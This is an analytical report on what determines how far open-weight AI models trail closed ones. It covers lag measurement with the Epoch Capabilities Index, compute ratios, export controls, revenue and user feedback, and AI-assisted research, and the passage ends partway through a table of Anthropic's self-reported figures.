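# What determines how far open AI models lag behind closed ones

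## What the lag is and how it is calculated

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Its developer gradually adjusts them as the model processes enormous amounts of text and, later, attempts tasks with checkable answers. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and share it.

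A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models are closed. An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (with its Kimi models) and Z.ai (with GLM) have released many of the strongest open models. "Open" here refers only to the weights. Developers often keep the training data and code private, and some licences restrict commercial use. Some companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, offers Qwen3-Max only as a service.

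The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Closed models have held it for nearly all of the time since early 2023, and open models have reached the same levels some months later. The lag is the time from when a closed model reaches a level of capability to when the first open model does, measured by release date unless stated otherwise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before comparable hacking ability becomes available without the same safeguards.

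Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is the better model despite using about a sixth of the compute, mostly because algorithms and data improved in the 21 months between the two releases. To account for such improvements, researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.

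### Months and points

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred graduate-level science questions. Testing open and closed models on the same benchmark allows two comparisons. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open model on the same date. The lag is the time an open model takes to match a closed model's score. The lag can be short even when the score gap is wide, if the best models are improving quickly.

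*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares open and closed models in June 2026 using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of current benchmarks. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index that day, so the score gap was 9 points.

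No single benchmark measures the lag well over several years. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, which means the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to avoid this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* says it does this by comparing models wherever several have been tested on the same benchmarks. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), received funding from Google DeepMind, which develops closed models, but Epoch runs the index independently.

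The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ (this is the ECI) and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. On WeirdML, a model at ECI 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores together, so a model's ECI can shift a little when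 new results come in for other models.

The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. Differences between scores are still meaningful, and in principle ten points represent the same step anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so some new open models enter the comparison late.

### One pair of models, several lags

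OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, on 12 September 2024. It passed score levels on several benchmarks that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025, and it was the first open model to pass several of those levels. The lag for these levels is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

This is about as clean as such a measurement gets. The ECI scores that Epoch AI lists for the surrounding months complicate it slightly.

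| Model | Type | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | closed | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | closed | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | closed | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | open | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | open | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 |

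A single number for "the lag" is always an average over some range of levels, and the choice of range can change it by months. For example, R1 raised the open record by 6.6 points in one day, from 133.1 to 139.7. Closed models had covered the lower part of that range, up to 136.6, on 12 September 2024, so the lag there is 130 days. They did not cover the upper part until o1 on 17 December, so the lag there is 34 days. The average over the whole range, weighted by points, is 85 days, or 2.8 months.

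The pair also helps to separate two questions that people often confuse. The backward-looking question is how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now reached. On 20 January 2025 the answer was 4.3 months, because R1 had reached the closed level of September 2024. The forward-looking question is when open models will reach today's closed level, which can only be answered once they do. On 20 January the best closed model was o1, at 142.7. DeepSeek's May version of R1 came within a point of o1, well inside the margin of error, 5.3 months after o1's release, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking clearly passed it after 7.2 months. The forward-looking lag therefore turned out to be between five and seven months, compared with a backward-looking lag of about four.

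A forward-looking lag can't be measured until it ends, so an average over completed lags leaves out those still running, some of which may prove long, and any estimate of today's forward-looking lag is a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags in July 2026 for Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, comparing Chinese with American models rather than open with closed ones. For the backward-looking lag, K3's ECI fell between those of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives 5.3 months counting from the release of the first or 4.4 months from the release of the second. K3's ECI was still preliminary at the time, but Epoch AI's later figure, 157.3, is also between the two. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos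 Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release in April 2026. Trends for the two fastest Chinese developers gave a little under nine months. These forward-looking figures are much less certain, because they extrapolate straight lines towards a model whose ECI scaling01 also had to estimate.

Model capability rises in jumps with each release, so every such calculation needs a rule for open models that fall between two closed ones. Counting from the closed model just below the open one gives a longer lag than counting from the one just above. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the open and closed models and measure the distance between the lines. For K3 this gave 6.1 months, which is outside the range given by the two neighbouring closed models. A smooth line will also miss a real break in the trend, if K3 was one.

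### Epoch's two averages

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounded to about 3 months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch AI calculated the lag like the 85-day average above, but over the whole range of levels that both groups had reached. It also counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125, counted as matching GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. The lag disappeared in 2024 when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and returned when OpenAI released o1-mini.

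Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of 4 months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, with a score gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11). For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To test this, it randomly resamples its set of benchmark scores many times, recomputes the index each time, and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. This is a generous test, and the average lag rises to 6 months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed frontier's.

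A daily average of the lag depends on how often open developers release models, as well as on how good each model is. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The closed frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. By the strict rule, the lag was therefore about five months on the day K2.6 was released. No open model with a higher score appeared in the following weeks, so by 28 May the lag had grown to a little over six months.

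The gap in ECI points provides a rough check on the lag in months. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points corresponds to roughly seven months of progress. That is much closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline estimate of four. The generous treatment of ties probably explains most of the difference.

The two averages don't prove that the lag grew from three months to four, because the methods differ and the interval around the earlier figure easily includes the later one. Settling whether the lag is growing takes other measurements. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still listed the May figure as the latest for general capability, with a separate estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities.

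Both averages may also be too low, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because developers of open models tune more aggressively for the public ones. Second, leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, and a model without enough public test results gets no ECI.

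### Release dates and training dates

Every lag so far runs from one release date to another. But a developer may finish training a model months before releasing it, and spend the time on safety tests, on making the model cheaper to run, or simply waiting. The time between the end of training and release is the hold-back time. A release date is the end of training plus the hold-back time, for the leader and for the follower alike, so subtracting one release date from the other and rearranging gives

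*training lag = release lag + leader's hold-back time − follower's hold-back time*

where the training lag is the time between the two dates on which training ended. If both developers wait equally long, the hold-back times cancel and release dates give the right answer. If the leader waits longer, release dates make the follower look closer than it is.

The correction can be large. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, so training ended in early August 2022. If the release lag between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months, the training lag was about 21 months, assuming that DeepSeek released its model immediately after training. For Anthropic's Mythos, Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February 2026 and count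 114 days until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. With a release lag of 4 months and a follower that releases immediately, the formula gives a training lag of nearly 8 months.

The figure for Mythos is less certain than the one for GPT-4. The mid-February date is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February. It is less clear when the wait ended. Counting to 7 April, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview as part of a programme called Project Glasswing, gives 51 days instead of 114. Fable 5 may also be a smaller model trained from Mythos, as scaling01 suspects, in which case some of the 114 days went into making a different model.

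Developers of open models also hold them back, though usually for less time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, so the release date of an open model can be ambiguous by a week or two. Such delays affect the trend in the lag only if their length changes. Cloutier and colleagues therefore argue against the idea that safety testing at the closed developers explains why open models have lately caught up faster, since the long wait before GPT-4's release shows that holding models back is not new.

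Which lag to use depends on the purpose. People preparing for the day when anyone can download a given capability need the lag between release dates. The training lag measures how far apart developers are in what they can build, but it is usually a guess because companies seldom say when training ended.

Four factors may determine the length of the lag. Training cost may set it, because a developer with less money has to wait until better algorithms and cheaper chips bring a given level of capability within its budget. Feedback from use may lengthen it, because a developer with many customers sees where its model fails and earns the revenue to train the next one. The spread of knowledge may shorten it, through published research, staff who change employers, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). Developers' own decisions may also shorten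 the lag, when a company delays the release of a finished closed model, or lengthen it, when a company stops publishing its models' weights. All four factors can play a part. For example, a developer could fall behind because of cost, partly catch up through distillation, and then decide to keep its best model closed.

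## The view that training cost sets the lag

On this view, open models lag because their developers have less computing power than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The length of the lag depends on how much less they have and how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips or new funding make up the difference.

Anson Ho makes a detailed case for this view in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He argues that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that many Chinese developers and developers of open models have about a tenth as much as the leaders. They sometimes manage to use it more efficiently. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that. But greater efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders, because leaders who adopt the same techniques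 still have ten times the compute.

A developer short of compute could gain such an advantage by copying the leaders' methods, training on their models' outputs, or inventing better methods. Ho doubts that copying methods helps followers much more than leaders, who can copy in return. He thinks training on a stronger model's outputs probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

Inventing better methods is the only one of these that could put a follower ahead, and Ho takes it seriously. Scarcity pushes researchers to economise, and a small training run that fails costs little, so a poorer company can try ideas that a richer one would consider too risky for its largest runs. DeepSeek has produced several widely admired efficiency methods this way. But testing whether a method still works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more on larger runs. Ho also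 estimates that the leaders pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He notes that modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

Even a large efficiency gain may only keep a follower from falling further behind. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which it released a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, 2026). The usual estimate for the whole field is similar, about threefold a year, so the leaders were probably improving about as fast.

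### What the compute pays for

The final run is the training that produces the released model. Its compute is easy to estimate when the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Most large open models use only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count in the estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models. This works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as for DeepSeek-V3.

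Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such figures into dollars by dividing the FLOP by what a chip actually delivers in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume that chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour and reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed. On those assumptions, V4-Pro's final run cost between about $12 million and $54 million, or less if DeepSeek used lower numerical precision. Kimi K3 is bigger, with 104 billion active parameters according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). If its run was as long as V4-Pro's, it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4, and cost roughly twice as much as V4-Pro's.

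These are small sums for companies that raise hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If the final training run were the only cost, money could hardly explain a lag of several months.

Most of the spending goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two much smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The three companies spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models they never released, and other research.

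These shares are rough. They measure spending, and chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending. MiniMax's figures also include video models, one of which, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of its training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the research total still includes work on video.

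According to Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the reported $4.6 million cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking was not an official figure. He added that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it.

If leaders spend most of their money finding out what works, however, a follower that learns the answer can skip much of the search and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that prediction, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Ho argues from the same data that copying can't be removing the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend far more on them than on final runs. I would conclude only that followers still need experiments, because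 nobody knows how much more they would have had to spend without the leaders' example.

Reinforcement learning adds another cost. The model attempts tasks, and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, during which chips run further below their peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak, so the same number of operations costs perhaps twice as much as in the earlier stages. The developer also needs tasks and somewhere for the model to attempt them. Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million sandboxes, small isolated virtual computers where it could run code and change files, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot's software generates the tasks automatically and gives a reward only when the final state of the sandbox is right, for example when a program passes its tests. DeepSeek trained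 a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding, and then trained V4 to combine their skills. Each specialist needs its own reinforcement learning, which the six-operations estimate above doesn't include.

Finally, a developer needs chips to serve its users, often the same chips its researchers want. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Moonshot ran so short of compute after K3's launch that it had to pause new subscriptions, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Serving users also brings in revenue that can pay for more compute, which is part of the case for feedback from use.

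### How large the difference is

Epoch AI has compiled figures on compute spending for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last row shows the two Chinese companies' figures scaled up to a full year.

| Compute spending, $ million | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
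| Total | 6,800 | 180 | 192 |
| Total at a yearly rate | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |

Anthropic therefore spent about 11 times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Part of that difference comes from Anthropic's much larger number of paying users. On compute for research and development alone, it spent a little over 7 times as much. But MiniMax and Z.ai don't pool their chips, and Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on that compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

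Anthropic did not have the most compute in 2025 either. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of that year, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026) would cover about two weeks of that spending.

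The compute used for final training runs also differs by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open model released almost six months later.

Compute in the final training run is a poor guide to which model is better, though. xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. But Grok 4 has an ECI of 147.4, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 145.6 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Ho answers that the Grok models are probably inefficient for their size, and that his argument concerns a company's total compute rather than one run. That is fair, but the focus on total compute makes his argument harder to test, because few companies disclose their totals. A regression study of 809 models, discussed later, tests the link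 between compute and performance more broadly.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

A simple calculation turns a difference in compute into a lag. It is an illustration, since nobody knows the inputs precisely. Suppose that the leader has effective compute $E$ today and the follower has $E/k$, where $k$ is the compute ratio. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, it will have $E \cdot G^T / k$ after $T$ years. It draws level with where the leader is today when $G^T = k$, so the lag in years is

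$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln G}$$

The formula assumes that two developers with the same effective compute build equally capable models. Capability can rise steeply or slowly with compute, as long as the relation is the same for both.

Epoch AI estimates that, over the long run, the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year and that better algorithms have contributed a further threefold a year, which together give $G = 15$. More recent figures are broadly consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its total computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and the savings from better algorithms between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 work out at nearly threefold a year.

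With $k = 10$ and $G = 15$, the lag is 10 months. Other values give the following lags, in months.

| Compute ratio $k$ | $G = 7.5$ | $G = 15$ | $G = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 10.6 |

Most measured lags are shorter than the 10 months that a tenfold difference predicts. At $G = 15$, Epoch AI's average of 4 months for open models implies a $k$ of about 2.5, and its stricter average of 6 months implies about 4. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, which implies about 5. The longest lag in recent data is closer to the prediction, at 8.4 months, which implies a $k$ of nearly 7. That lag began when GPT-5 reached an ECI of 150 in August 2025 and ended when Kimi K2.6 became the first open model on Epoch AI's list to pass it.

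So a tenfold difference in compute gives a lag of about the right size, but too long by a factor of around two. There are several possible reasons:

- Followers may get extra effective compute from the leaders' ideas and outputs. If they have a tenth of the compute and $k$ is 2.5, these gains are worth a factor of four, which is about what Ho suspects for distillation.
- Release dates make the lag look too short when leaders hold their models back. The training lag of nearly 8 months calculated earlier from Mythos would imply a $k$ of about 6.
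- The leaders spread their compute over many users and products, so their advantage on any one model may be smaller than their advantage in total spending.
- Growth may have been faster than 15. The spread of reasoning methods in 2024 and 2025 gave an unusually large gain in efficiency.

The formula can't tell these apart, so a measured lag of 4 months does not show that compute matters less than Ho thinks.

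For a fixed $k$, slower growth on both sides makes the lag longer. If training compute grew only 2.5 times a year and algorithms still improved threefold, $G$ would be 7.5, and a tenfold difference would mean a lag of almost 14 months instead of 10. This is realistic because training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The score gap would stay about the same despite the longer lag if scores rise by a fixed amount for each doubling of effective compute. Faster growth can also keep the lag from rising when the difference in compute widens. If $k$ doubled from 10 to 20 while $G$ rose from 15 to 34, the lag would still be 10 months.

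The leader's and follower's effective compute may also grow at different rates, in which case the backward-looking and forward-looking lags differ. The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader has been growing, and the forward-looking lag on how fast the follower will grow. The compute used in DeepSeek's final training runs grew threefold between V3 and V4-Pro, or about twofold a year. With threefold annual gains from algorithms, that makes $G = 6$ for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had a tenth of the effective compute of a leader growing 15-fold a year, it would be where the leader was 10 months ago but would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level, and $k$ would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. Moonshot's compute may have grown much faster than DeepSeek's. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies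 about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K3's run was as long as V4-Pro's, Moonshot increased its training compute sevenfold in a year.

### What could change the ratio

In April 2026, Ho tentatively guessed that the overall difference in compute had not changed much, and that this had kept the capability gap about the same. He expected little narrowing over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips, while US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

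Export controls raise $k$ only as far as Chinese developers can't get around them. Trade data suggest that some can. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, and Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That is small beside OpenAI's budget for 2026, but more than five times what MiniMax and Z.ai together were spending on research compute in a year. Smuggling on this scale could therefore matter a great deal to individual Chinese developers, if the chips reached them.

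Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot ran one of its K3 benchmarks on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip from a supplier it did not name, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company has not disclosed where the H200s are. US legislators voted in January 2026 for a bill to stop such rentals. In the longer term, Chinese chip production could make the export controls matter less. Ho thinks China is more likely to catch up in chips the further ahead one looks, but he gives no date.

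A shortage of chips or power slows growth for everyone, which lengthens the lag even if $k$ stays the same. It can also raise $k$, because companies that bought their chips before prices rose have an advantage over those buying now. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. He calculates that a newcomer buying chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to serve a model as a company running older chips it has already paid off. But if the leaders run out of power or chips first, their growth slows while smaller companies keep growing, and $k$ falls.

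Matsuoka also expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Over the same period, he expects the cost of matching the previous frontier, by starting from an existing open model, to fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million. These scenario figures depend heavily on his assumptions about growth and memory prices. If they are roughly right, cost will keep most open developers from reaching the frontier but will do little to stop them from matching the previous one. The length of the lag would then depend on other things, such as how soon someone releases a strong open model to start from.

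New funding can change $k$ faster than new chip factories can. Moonshot was raising funds at a valuation of $4.8 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026), and by May investors valued it at over $20 billion. A well-funded developer can rent computing capacity instead of owning it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has leased capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to publish its models' weights.

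The leaders can also run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Ho described these gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the ratio of effective compute will grow even if the ratio of chips stays fixed.

The largest change in the lag could come from a company's decision about whether to publish its weights, without anyone buying more chips. The relevant $k$ compares the leader with the best-equipped company that publishes its weights, and that company could be large. Meta had more than half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. At $G = 15$, that difference corresponds to a lag of only about two and a half months. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, so its compute did not shorten the lag in that case.

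## The view that feedback from use widens the lag

The leaders' advantage in computing power may itself be partly a result of their lead. Customers pay for the best model, and its developer spends the revenue on chips. Their use of the model also shows the developer where it fails, and the company's own researchers use it to help build its successor. A follower with a weaker model and few customers gets less revenue, less feedback and less help with research, so the lag should grow even if the follower does nothing wrong.

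The lag widens even if closed models improve only slightly faster than open ones. Suppose the best closed models gain 18 ECI points a year and the best open models gain 15. The score gap then grows by 3 points a year, which closed models gain in two months, so the lag grows by two months every year. Starting from a gap of 8 points, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, the lag would rise from 5.3 months to 7.3 after one year and 11.3 after three.

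*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the number *e*). At that rate, gaining 18 points a year requires 16-fold annual growth in effective compute, and gaining 15 points requires tenfold growth. To produce such a difference, feedback would have to make the leader's annual growth factor 1.6 times the follower's.

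### Revenue

Anthropic's income shows how quickly revenue from a popular model can fund the next one. Cloutier and colleagues put the company's annual recurring revenue (current income scaled up to a full year) at more than $65 billion in August 2026. That is almost ten times what Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. By their account, nearly all of the revenue came after May 2025, when Anthropic made Claude Code, a tool in which its models write and run programs, generally available. The revenue figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own tracking, not from audited accounts.

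Spending on chips to serve users roughly indicates how much smaller the followers' business is. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic's annualized spending on these chips was nearly 40 times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

But revenue does not yet pay for most of the leaders' research. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of the AI laboratories' spending in expectation of future returns. Fast-growing sales still make it easier to raise money, but a follower can also raise money on the strength of one good model, as Moonshot did when its valuation more than quadrupled in the first months of 2026. The feedback loop would become stronger if investors grew cautious and companies had to fund themselves from revenue.

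Serving customers also takes chips and researchers' time. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand suggest that Chinese developers keep up partly because they have so few users. They don't need chips to serve a billion people, and their researchers spend less time on what business customers want.

Cheap open models could weaken the revenue loop. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that open models will become good enough, at a fraction of the price, to destroy the leaders' profit margins. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argues that prices fall sharply for each task once an open model can do it, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. On his account, the leaders' revenue depends on staying ahead, so a shorter lag would leave them less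 money to rebuild their lead.

Revenue is of little use if there is nowhere to put the chips it buys. Companies cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### What a developer learns from its users

Suppose a customer asks for a program, the model gets it wrong, and the customer corrects it or gives up. If the developer records these exchanges, its staff can see which kinds of requests fail, build similar tasks with checkable results, and use them in reinforcement learning. A company with few users has to guess which tasks matter.

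Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test made from records of use. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers used Claude Code, and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The same kind of record could also supply training tasks.

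Anthropic's own staff ran these sessions. A company's terms of service and its customers' settings determine whether it may train on their conversations, and business contracts often forbid it. The company can still have its staff write new tasks that resemble known failures. It is hard to tell how much either practice contributes because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, hardly any estimates exist even of what laboratories spend on data.

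Outsiders can easily misread signs of a fast feedback system. In July 2026, DeepSeek was updating a preview version of a model every day, and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect took this as evidence of such a system. In the same conversation, Lambert guessed that DeepSeek was simply uploading successive versions from the end of a training run.

The evidence that the leaders know more about what users need is better, though it rests on the judgement of a few experienced people. Lambert thinks the leading American laboratories have a better sense of which capabilities matter in practice. Brand found that Kimi K3 wrote simpler and more readable code than OpenAI's models, but that OpenAI's coding tool then found unusual cases K3 had missed. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. They attribute this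 partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. If they are right, feedback from users may widen the lag in usefulness but hardly affect the lag in ECI.

Lambert's main observation counts against this view. In February 2026 he wrote that the gap was holding at about six months, although he had expected it to widen because the developers of the best closed models have far more research compute, purchased data and user data. He wrote that these advantages were providing "relatively fine margins", and suggests that this may be because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute.

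ECI scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and on the slope from Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling adds 4.5 points. That is a small difference on a benchmark chart, but it equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year. Lambert's observation is therefore evidence against a runaway lead. It is weaker evidence against the claim that user data adds a month or two to the lag, especially since he considers all the advantages together and nobody has measured the effect of user data separately.

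Followers can also get useful data without users. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the laboratories seemed to buy. By July they were hearing that this had begun to change, though Brand doubts that the laboratories had told them everything. He adds that followers may pay less for the same data by buying it later than the leaders. Lambert expects open models to stay close in programming because developers can use public code and let a computer check the results. A leader's users should matter most for work that a computer can't easily check, such as judging whether a report is convincing. This advantage would grow if customers came to pay mainly for such work, and shrink if a good market for that kind of data developed.

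### Models that help build their successors

A developer can also use its models to write code, run experiments and look for mistakes, so its researchers finish more work before the next model is due. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. All the figures below are self-reported.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) | code records |
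| Lines of code added per engineer per day | level of 2024 | 8 times as many (April–June 2026) | code records |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | rating by a Claude model |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | about 3-fold (May 2025) | about 52-fold (April 2026) | timed test |
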